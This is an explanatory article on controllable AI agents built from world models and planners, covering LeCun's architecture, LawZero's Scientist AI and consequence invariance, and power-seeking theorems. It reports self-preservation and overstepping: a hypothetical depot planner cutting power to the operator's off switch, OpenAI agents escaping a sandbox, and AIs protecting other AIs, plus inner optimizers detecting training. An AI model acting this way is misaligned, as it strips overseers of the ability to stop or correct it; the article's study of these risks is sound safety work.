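# Bounded objectives and world-model-based planning for controllable AI agents

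## Agents built from a world model, a planner and a stated objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of some outcome. Many current agents learn how the world works and what to aim for in a single training process, which stores both in the same numerical weights. Control engineers have long kept the two separate. They give a machine a model that predicts the results of each possible action, and a planning procedure that searches those predictions for the actions that best serve an objective the engineers write themselves. Some AI researchers want to build far more capable agents this way, partly for safety. If the agent's objective is stated in one place, people can read it, correct it and limit it so that the agent has a task it can finish. An objective limited in amount, time, scope or side effects is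 called a bounded objective.

In a hypothetical parcel depot, an agent runs the vans and must deliver 100 parcels by 18:00. It receives the order list, each van's position and battery charge, and traffic camera images. It can load vans, route them and send them to charge. An operator at a console can switch the agent off at any moment.

### The parts and the planning rule

The state is everything about the depot and the town that affects what happens next: where each parcel is, how full the batteries are, which roads are blocked, what time it is, and whether the agent is on. The agent never observes all of this, so a learned model works from a latent state, an internal summary that it computes from the observations so far. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing the two, since the state belongs to the environment, while the model constructs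 the latent state, which need not match the state one to one. A bad summary can even make prediction look perfect, because a model that encodes every situation as the same constant will predict that constant without error, yet be useless for making decisions.

The world model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. Yann LeCun explained it this way to a general audience, as reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Engineers can train such a model without a reward, using records of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. They adjust the weights until the model gives high probability to what followed. Ordinary video also helps and is far more plentiful, but a model trained only on video averages over whatever the people on film were doing, which,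 as Zhu points out, limits its use for planning.

The objective is whatever the planner has to achieve: a score, a target or a set of constraints. If it assigns a number to each state or history of the world, it is a utility function. The planner is the search procedure, and its horizon is the number of steps ahead for which it counts consequences. With a utility function $U$, a horizon of $H$ steps and a world model $p_\theta$, the planner at time $t$ solves

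$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{t+H} U(s_k)\right], \qquad s_{k+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_k, a_k).$$

Here $a_k$ is an action, $s_k$ is a state as the model represents it, and the expectation is over the possible futures under the model. The planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest expected total utility. The agent then carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again from the new state. Engineers call this model-predictive control. Replanning after each action lets the agent use new observations to correct its predictions when they go wrong. Many authors minimize a cost instead of maximizing a utility, which gives the same rule if the cost is $-U$.

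Suppose that at 16:30 the depot has delivered 92 parcels and the last 8 are on one van. The objective gives one point for each parcel delivered by 18:00. The model predicts that if the van takes the ring road, there is a 0.9 chance that all 8 parcels arrive in time and a 0.1 chance that a jam lets only 3 through, for an expected 7.5. It predicts that the town centre route will deliver 6 for certain. The planner sends the van towards the ring road. Ten minutes later, a camera shows a lorry across the slip road. The chance that all 8 arrive in time falls to 0.2, which lowers the expected number for the ring road to 4. The town centre route would still deliver 5, so the planner turns the van round.

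If the manager had written the objective as one point for delivering all 100 parcels on time and zero otherwise, the same planner with the same model would have kept the van on the ring road, because staying there gave a 0.2 chance of delivering them all on time and leaving gave none. "Deliver 100 parcels by 18:00" fits both this objective and the one the manager actually wrote.

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Charging the vans isn't part of the depot's objective, but plans that include charging deliver more parcels and so score higher. The same is true of anything else that deliveries depend on, including keeping the agent switched on.

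### What changes when reward trains the agent directly

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's task and its observations so far to an action or to probabilities over actions. The planner above is in effect a policy that the agent computes anew at each step. In model-free reinforcement learning, engineers instead train a network to be the policy. The network tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The depot's engineers might train the network on thousands of simulated days, with a reward for each parcel that is on time, and then install it.

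Engineers do not need to install the reward function with a trained policy. Zhu describes optimization in such a policy, even one trained inside a world model, as "amortized into the policy parameters". The network produces an action at once, without searching when it makes a decision. As a result, no part of the network is labeled "parcels by 18:00". The weights may encode that goal, or they may encode something that went along with it in the simulated days, such as keeping the vans moving, and the difference shows only on a day unlike the training days. Engineers can let the policy take the task as an input, so that the operator can type in a new deadline, but training still determines how the network responds to it. In the planning agent, the deadline is a term that an engineer can find and edit, and when a van turns left, there is a record of the predicted outcomes that made left score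 better than right. How easily an engineer can interpret that record depends on the latent state.

### LeCun's architecture

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper from his time as chief AI scientist at Meta, is the most developed proposal for building general-purpose agents this way. He claims little novelty for the components and notes that forward models have been standard in optimal control since the 1950s. His contribution is mainly to combine learned versions of the components into one system. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the system as having six modules.

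Perception turns sensor signals into an estimate of the current state, ideally at several levels of detail. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts plausible futures, with several predictions when the situation is uncertain. LeCun wants it to predict abstract representations rather than pixels. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand, where anyone can predict that the pen will fall but not exactly in which direction. His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) lets the encoder drop such unpredictable detail. To stop the encoder from dropping everything by giving every input the same representation, training also rewards representations that stay informative about their input.

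The cost module holds the objective. It outputs a single number, which LeCun calls energy and glosses as the agent's discomfort, and the agent acts to keep that number low over time. The number has two sources. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and no training changes it. For a robot, LeCun's examples include excessive force on the body and low energy reserves, but also social terms, such as a cost for human pain. The critic is a trained network that looks at a state and predicts how much intrinsic cost lies further ahead, so that the agent need not simulate every plan to its end. Each source is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

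$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s),$$

where the $IC_i$ are the fixed terms, the $TC_j$ the trained ones, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ their weights. In the depot, a fixed term might penalize a van for entering a pedestrian street, while a critic learns that a half-empty battery at noon tends to mean undelivered parcels at six.

The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, the cost module adds up their energy, and the actor revises the sequence to lower the total. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in any action would affect the total and adjust all the actions at once to reduce it. Where that fails, the system can use older search methods. This process, which LeCun calls Mode-2, follows the planning rule from above with the sign reversed. Because Mode-2 is slow, he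 adds Mode-1, in which the agent trains a policy network to imitate the plans that Mode-2 found and then uses the network to act without planning.

A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the critic learns from them. The top-level configurator prepares the other modules for each task, sets subgoals and chooses the weights in the cost formula. LeCun leaves open how the configurator should learn to break a large task into subgoals.

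### The claim of control by design

In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) listed "controllable & safe" among his requirements for advanced AI and added: "By design, not by fine-tuning." Fine-tuning is further training to improve a finished model's behavior. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that large language models depend on it. His alternative splits the objective into a task objective, which measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which nobody can change after the agent is built. The guardrail objectives penalize any predicted state that breaks a rule, at every step of the plan and at every level of planning. The agent would therefore check every plan against the rules before acting on it.

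This structural difference is real, but the 2022 design qualifies it in several ways. The cost terms are fixed, but the configurator sets their weights $u_i$, and a guardrail with a weight near zero has almost no effect. LeCun himself warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the agent's drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. Because the terms are summed, the planner can also accept a higher value on one to lower another. If entering the pedestrian street adds 5 points and each late parcel adds 1, the planner will take a shortcut through the street that keeps 6 parcels from being late. The planner also minimizes the critic's estimate, which is learned rather than written by a person. Finally, in Mode-1 the agent picks actions without consulting the world model or the cost. While it runs on skills it has compiled into reflexes, it is a trained policy with its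 goals in the network weights, much like the agents LeCun wants to replace.

LeCun's case against language models is separate from the claim about control, which does not depend on what language models can do. In 2024 he argued that if each piece of text carries a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ pieces is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At $e = 0.01$, an answer of 100 pieces has a 37 percent chance of being correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so it does not apply to a model that notices and fixes its mistakes. In 2024 LeCun also listed mathematics among the things language models are not good for, but he later told Gamble that coding and mathematics are the two domains where they do work.

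LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a company built on these ideas. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). AMI Labs promises systems that "are controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails". This keeps the substance of the earlier claim but drops the words "by design". At Brown in April 2026, LeCun supported the claim by saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences is a bad way to act and might be dangerous. He is right, but a planner uses its predictions to pursue whatever objective it has, even a badly written one.

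In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That October, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes. If he is right, obeying a stated objective did not prevent the harm, yet his own architecture is meant to produce agents that obey one. Safety then depends on the objective itself, where Byrnes, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, sees a hard technical problem that nobody has solved.

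Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, starts instead with a predictor that does not act, which he calls the Scientist AI. LawZero, which he launched in Montreal in June 2025, aims to make that system honest and then, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes, use it as a guardrail for other AI systems.

### Four premises

The case for controllable agents of this kind rests on four premises.

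1. The world model has no goals. It predicts what would happen to parcels, vans and people, and nothing in its training favors predictions that steer events.
2. Planning adds only the goal that people supplied. The search for plans that deliver parcels by 18:00 brings in no further aims that would set the agent against its operator.
3. People can state that goal correctly over world states. The depot's objective has to pick out the right situations among the latent states of a learned model, and those have to be the situations the manager had in mind.
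4. People can bound the goal and still get useful work. The agent stops at 100 parcels, leaves the rest of the town as it was, accepts the switch, and the parcels arrive.

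## Whether a predictor can be trained without goals of its own

The first premise is that a world model can predict what would happen to parcels, vans and people without favoring any outcome. LawZero defends this premise for a system that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, calls an agent goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine meets this definition because it favors winning over losing. A classifier trained to match the frequencies in its data does not, but it would if engineers made one class count double in training.

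A predictor could acquire goals in three ways, and LawZero has a different answer to each. Engineers might reward it for how its published forecasts turn out, which would also reward it for influencing events. It might learn to imitate the people who wrote its training text, who had goals of their own. Or training might accidentally produce an optimizer inside the network, a part that pursues some goal nobody rewarded.

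### Forecasts that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one whose announcement changes the event predicted. Suppose an AI system publishes a weekly forecast of the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the published figure is below 50 percent, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5 percent. If it is 50 percent or more, they panic and the chance is 98 percent. Only forecasts of 5 percent and 98 percent are right once depositors have read them.

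A common way to score a forecast $q$ is log loss, which is $-\ln q$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. When the forecast has no influence on the event, log loss rewards honesty, because the expected loss is lowest when $q$ equals the true probability. Here the true probability depends on $q$. The expected losses of the two self-fulfilling forecasts, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are

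$$L(0.05) = -0.05\ln 0.05 - 0.95\ln 0.95 \approx 0.199,$$

$$L(0.98) = -0.98\ln 0.98 - 0.02\ln 0.02 \approx 0.098.$$

Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has about half the loss because an almost certain run is easier to predict than a calm week with a 5 percent risk. If engineers score the system on realized outcomes, training therefore pushes it towards the forecast that causes the run. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a blunter example: a footballer playing for Brazil can predict that Brazil will lose, then make the prediction accurate by throwing the game.

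A world model inside a planning agent could go wrong in the same way. If the depot's engineers kept whichever version of the model made the smallest errors in use, they would favor versions whose forecasts lead the planner to send vans down quiet roads, where travel times are easy to predict, even when this makes the parcels arrive later.

One remedy is the counterfactual oracle, proposed by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. A random device occasionally erases the forecast before anyone reads it, and only erased forecasts count towards the score. If the chance of a run is 5 percent when no forecast is published, then 5 percent is the best forecast, and the depositors' reaction no longer affects the score. But the forecast gives only the chance of a run if nobody sees it. In a week when the bank is already in trouble and that chance is 60 percent, the best forecast is 60 percent,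 and publishing it raises the chance to 98 percent.

Fornasiere and colleagues instead propose asking the predictor about every possible forecast. During training, engineers ask how probable the event would be if the predictor were to output $q$, for many values of $q$. For the bank, the right answer is 5 percent for every $q$ below one half and 98 percent for every $q$ of one half or more. The predictor reports this pattern without choosing which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that making such counterfactual answers accurate is an open problem.

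The choice falls to the scaffold, ordinary code around a model that asks it questions and turns the answers into actions. In LawZero's formal paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have the scaffold look for a forecast that remains correct after publication:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

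Here $Q(y \mid x)$ is the predictor's probability for statement $y$ in context $x$, $\widetilde{Q}$ is what the scaffold publishes, and "do" means that the scaffold publishes $q$ regardless of what the predictor would have output. If several values satisfy the equation, the scaffold selects one using an explicit, auditable rule, such as choosing the value with the lowest predicted harm, which gives 5 percent for the bank. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested selecting the forecast that commits least about the future, regardless of consequences. This rule also gives 5 percent, because it favors the more uncertain forecast, whereas log loss favors the more certain one.

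Some events have no such value. For example, a regulator might rescue the bank whenever the forecast chance of a run reaches 50 percent. If the rescue cuts the chance to 2 percent, and the chance is otherwise 80 percent, every published forecast is wrong. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold pick a number that approximately minimizes the gap between the forecast and the true chance. In this example, that number is just under 50 percent, about 30 points below the true chance of 80 percent.

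A simpler safeguard, which LawZero also adopts, is to train only on a fixed set of records. No forecast can change whether depositors ran on a bank in 1931, so influence over events cannot lower the loss on that record. But engineers can reintroduce the feedback by accident. Suppose they train two versions on the same records, publish both sets of forecasts for a year, and keep the version with the lower loss. If one version tends to put the chance of a bank run at 5 percent and the other at 98 percent, they will keep the second, whose forecasts cause the runs they predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid choosing between versions based on results after deployment. Events after deployment can enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as further records to explain.

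### Consequence invariance

The general principle behind these rules is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions. Bengio and colleagues give it in two forms. The informal one, a rule for engineers, is that nothing in the training objective, the weight updates or the choice between versions may depend on the consequences of deploying the answers, whether real, predicted or desired. The predictor can still forecast consequences when someone asks about them.

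The formal version is a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a relabeling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every probability in the prior, the system's beliefs before it saw any data. Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor after the same relabeling of its questions and answers. A predictor is consequence-invariant if $Q = \sigma Q$ for every such $\sigma$. A training process is consequence-invariant if

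$$\Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = \Pr(Q \to Q'),$$

where $\Pr(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that one training step turns predictor $Q$ into predictor $Q'$. Training must treat a predictor that tends to bring about one future exactly as it treats the mirror-image predictor that tends to bring about an equally probable alternative.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and any figure it publishes between 25 and 75 percent becomes the true probability. It could therefore steer the marker to +10 with accurate forecasts, by publishing 75 percent whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25 percent whenever it is to the right. An invariant predictor can't do this because it must treat left and right symmetrically. If it forecasts 75 percent at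 −5, it has to forecast 25 percent at +5, which makes the marker tend back towards 0.

A predictor can still steer the marker to 0 despite the symmetry, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the protection depends on how many usable symmetries the world has, but they do not analyze this. Swapping "run" and "no run" at the bank does not count as a usable symmetry, because the two are not equally probable, so the rule for engineers is easier to apply there. They say the formal requirement is hard to test from outside, and they leave open exactly how it relates to the informal rule.

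They do prove that their training target, the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, has the symmetry. $P_n$ is the set of probabilities that Bayes' rule yields from the prior and $n$ records. Relabeling changes neither the prior nor the records, so it cannot change the result. A predictor that answers 50 percent to everything also has the symmetry, so a predictor can be consequence invariant without being any good.

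### Learning from text without imitating its authors

People write to persuade, entertain and coordinate. A network that learns to continue their text learns how they pursue goals in writing, and its output can follow the same patterns. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that this could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems without any user asking them to.

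LawZero's answer is contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that every record is true. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record of who said what, where and when. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes a true record that Ptolemy wrote it. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet filled with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on it would repeat the claim, whereas a system trained on contextualized records would mainly learn more about the people who write it.

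The system still has to work out what is true, and it uses two learned parts to do so. The Predictor assigns probabilities to statements. The Explainer proposes latent statements, which are unobserved but might explain a record. For the record "a research team wrote that compound C lowers blood pressure", the Explainer must always propose "compound C lowers blood pressure", and it may add others, such as "the manufacturer paid the team". The Predictor estimates how probable each proposal is and how well it accounts for the record. Training favors explanations that also fit other records, such as trial measurements, rival papers and prescriptions. If the compound works, that fact explains many of these records.

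When someone later asks a question, the Predictor can answer directly or average over the Explainer's proposals. Suppose it gives a 0.7 chance that the compound works, a 0.8 chance of success in the next trial if it does, and a 0.1 chance if it does not. The average is

$$P(y) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(y \mid z) = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59.$$

A direct answer of 0.8 would contradict this, and training penalizes such contradictions.

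Bengio and colleagues have so far listed requirements for contextualization but given no finished algorithm for it. They also assume that facts about the world will usually explain the records better than habits of speech, and that a statement will keep its ordinary meaning in fields where the data contain few direct facts. They propose to test this by comparing the Predictor's answers across paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements. LawZero does not intend to start from an existing language model, so the Predictor has to learn language from scratch.

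With contextualization, a Predictor can still imitate people, but only if someone asks it to. Bengio and colleagues claim that an accurate Predictor could in principle do everything an ordinary language model does, because one can ask it how probable each next word is in a given author's text. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues therefore suggest that users ask only about facts and never about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD.

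### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it runs a guardrail, a check that blocks an output or action when its predicted risk of harm is too high. The same Predictor supplies the risk estimate. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. The scaffold then asks how probable a harmful event $H$ would be if it released that number, and how probable if it released nothing. It compares the two in log-odds, where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

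$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \mathrm{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{no release}).$$

In the example, the probability of harm after release is 30 percent. If the probability without release is 1 percent, $\Delta$ is about 3.7. When $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the scaffold withholds the number. Lu and Bengio describe the same check for an agent's proposed actions, such as installing a software patch that might interrupt an essential service.

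This is stricter than the guardrail in LeCun's design, which is one cost term among several, so enough late parcels can outweigh it. But because the scaffold uses log-odds, with $\alpha = 1$ it blocks an answer that raises the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 ($\Delta$ = 2.3) and releases one that raises it from 30 to 50 percent ($\Delta$ = 0.85). Designers who care about absolute risk would need a further rule. The check also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is reasonable for a question about toxins but less so for a van halfway across a junction. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent would need a cautious default action instead.

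### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

The guardrail relies on the Predictor, so a Predictor that underestimates harm can let its own harmful answers through. Training could produce such a network by accident, through an inner optimizer or ordinary error, even if engineers follow every rule. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its guarded answers together raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$ compared with a system that never answers.

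They sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, groups with nearly the same training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training starts. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training raises that share within a band. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

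If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. To prove this, note that the dangerous share in each band is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ before training, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. The share after training is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ in every band, and so is the average over the bands.

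If training made every Predictor in one of those bands dangerous, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be at least a billion, and the theorem's upper bound on the probability would be 1 or more, which is uninformative. The safety case therefore depends on evidence that the product is small.

For $R_{\text{shell}}$, the paper argues that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. The paper says that this figure is only illustrative and that its theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful, since a single network computes all 10,000 answers with the same weights.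 A single general error, such as treating flattery as always harmless, could produce all 10,000 misjudgments. If 1 percent of Predictors had this flaw, the dangerous share would be $10^{-2}$.

An appendix gives a finer bound, for the share of dangerous Predictors in a band $B$ after $t$ training steps:

$$\exp\left[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \ln N_H(B) - d_B\Psi_B\right].$$

The last term makes dangerous Predictors rare. Roughly, $d_B$ is the number of questions that the Predictor can answer, and $\Psi_B$ measures how unusual a harmful pattern of errors is. The other terms offset this effect. $N_H(B)$ counts the harmful patterns, $K_B^{\mu}$ measures how much the random starting weights already favour them, and $K_B(t)$ measures how much training adds to that bias by accident. The authors expect the last term to dominate because $d_B$ is astronomically large, but they warn that it can collapse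 if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors can vary widely with little effect on the loss. A shared misconception could be one such direction.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ rests on consequence invariance. If no training signal depends on what the answers bring about, training does not directly favor dangerous Predictors, and only accidental correlations can increase their share. That removes one cause of a large $C_{\text{bad}}$ but does not quantify the others. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether gradients and other quantities that the optimizer uses can predict which networks in a loss band are dangerous, and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but a failed search would not confirm it. Neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

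| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, given a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ |
| Both factors are small enough to matter | Argued informally, not measured |
| Enough training brings the Predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
| The guardrail is adequate if the Predictor equals the posterior | Assumed |
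| Statements keep their intended meaning after contextualization | Assumed, with proposed tests |
| Nobody has biased the prior or the data towards harm | Assumed |

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the chance of a dangerous system "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. Those conditions include the factors being small, so the theorem gives the case for safety a structure but does not prove it. Anyone who rejects the argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ can still use a weaker result about the limit of unlimited training, where the Predictor matches the posterior. That result still requires the guardrail to be adequate over a whole deployment, but many individually acceptable actions can add up to a large risk.

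### Objections and replies

Training on fixed data might itself favor an inner optimizer. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than rules of thumb. Bengio and colleagues answer that their bound covers harmful errors from any source. To cause $H$, an inner optimizer would have to make the guardrail underestimate harm repeatedly, which adds to the loss, and they expect few Predictors with the same loss to show that pattern. They add that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to sustain a plan across many answers.

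This reply is good against an optimizer that appears at random, but weaker if planning ability helps a network predict people who plan. Training would then favor that ability, and turning it against the guardrail might take only a small further change. In effect, the two sides disagree about the size of $C_{\text{bad}}$.

An inner optimizer would be harder to catch if it could tell training from deployment. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment in which language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had masked part of their internal activity or added noise to it. Engineers have used such masking, called dropout, during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model that detects it could infer that it is in training. The experiment did not test whether models act on that information.

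A network may also hold knowledge it does not report, which gives rise to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes the design as an attempt to let people query the model's beliefs directly. The Explainer must state its reasons in words, and the Predictor must assign them consistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network could hold beliefs it cannot express in language.

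No computer can calculate the exact posterior over every statement people might make, so the real Predictor will only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation does not by itself create a training incentive to steer the world, and that the guardrail can allow for error with wider margins and more refusals. They are right about steering, but margins help only if the system can roughly estimate its own error. Bengio and colleagues show that, if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it is asked in use, it becomes ever rarer for it to give unjustifiably confident answers, such as one above 95 percent where the posterior is below 90. Some such answers can remain at any finite stage of training. The paper leaves quantifying the remaining error to future work.

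Bengio and colleagues claim that the Predictor does not select its answers for their effects. This restricts its behavior, so "non-agentic" is more than a label on its outputs. In the marker example, the restriction excludes forecasts that steer towards +10, even though each of them is accurate. Bengio and colleagues agree that the system around a Predictor can still be an agent. The Predictor returns only probabilities, but a user could ask how likely each of 1,000 plans is to cure a cancer and then carry out the best one, which might involve building an agent. A truthful answer about a dangerous plan can also do as much damage as advice from an agent with goals. The defense against that is the guardrail and the limits on what users may ask.

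Some critics doubt that a system can learn causes without acting, because two theories can fit the same records and only an experiment can tell them apart. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that their system would average over both theories without trying to find out which is right, so people or the scaffold would have to run the experiment.

### Evidence so far, and what the safety case leaves out

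LawZero appears to have published no experiment with a trained Predictor by early October 2026. When it announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia on July 27, LawZero (2026) described training and evaluating the core components at scale as future work. MATS, a program that pairs junior researchers with mentors, offers projects on contextualization and uncertainty estimation on its *LawZero* page, so both are probably still under development.

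The closest test so far is *Latent Coherence* (October 2026). It tests whether existing language models' direct answers agree with the average over possible explanations, as in the blood pressure example, when the models have to infer the explanations from evidence in the prompt. Earlier research it cites found that language models violate even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. That gives LawZero a reason to train for consistency, but tests on models without this training can't show whether it works.

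Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to hidden goals in a single Predictor. They exclude:

- deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor;
- uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power;
- hazards that the data do not reveal, because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities;
- a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to cause harm;
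- hostile questions and instructions hidden in text;
- several Predictors that interact.

They also exclude agents built on the Predictor, although LawZero says its research is now heading toward such agents. Lu and Bengio describe a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, with the Predictor checking each consequential action. If engineers then trained the Predictor on feedback from the outcomes of those actions, they would restore the incentive that consequence invariance removes. Even without that training, the theorem would at most limit the chance that the Predictor is dangerous in the defined sense. In the depot, it would not cover which plans the planner picks using accurate forecasts.

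## How planning brings instrumental goals back

Suppose that LawZero's argument succeeds and the depot gets a world model with no goals of its own. The manager connects it to a planner whose objective is to deliver the parcels by 18:00 and does not mention the off switch. The plan takes ten steps, and before each step there is a 5 percent chance that the operator stops the agent. If nothing else can go wrong and the agent leaves the switch alone, the plan succeeds with probability

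$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Charging bay 4 shares a circuit with the operator's console. The world model has learned from the depot's records that a van charging there trips the breaker and cuts the console's power. Sending a van to bay 4 first adds one step to the plan. The operator can stop the agent before that step but not afterwards, so the longer plan succeeds with probability 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the shorter plan. The planner therefore sends a van to bay 4.

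No part of the system has malfunctioned. The world model gave accurate probabilities for two plans, and nothing in its training favored either. The objective has no term for survival and is already limited to a fixed number of parcels and a deadline. The instrumental goal of disabling the switch appears only when the planner ranks the model's predictions by the manager's objective.

The result does not depend on the particular numbers. With $n$ steps and a chance $p$ of a stop before each, the choice is between $(1-p)^n$ and $1-p$, and the second is larger whenever the plan has more than one step. If the operator stops the agent only once in 1,000 steps, disabling the switch still raises the chance of success from 99.0 to 99.9 percent. The detour can even be costly. If the trip to bay 4 has a chance $d$ of making the parcels late, the planner still makes the trip as long as

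$$0.95(1-d) > 0.95^{10}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad d < 1-0.95^{9} \approx 0.37.$$

The planner would not disable the switch if the objective penalized doing so, if no available action could do it, or if the world model did not represent the shared circuit. That omission is a poor safeguard, because engineers want the model to learn more about the depot.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

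The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

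They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves through a finite set of states, always sees which state it is in, and reaches a next state that depends only on the current state and its action. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number. An optimal policy collects the highest possible total, with rewards $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The power of a state $s$ is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

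$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ because the agent is already there, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

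Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions favor staying on by rearranging which states receive which rewards. If a reward function makes being switched off the best outcome, swapping that reward with the reward for a state in which the agent can remain makes staying on best. Each reward function that favors shutdown can thus be matched with one that favors staying on, so shutdown can never be best in a majority of the rearrangements. For example, if the depot's agent can end up off, idling in the yard, parked at a charger or circling the ring road, and these outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, being off is best in 6 of the 24 possible orders. With 99 alternatives to being off, it would be best in 1 percent of the possible orders.

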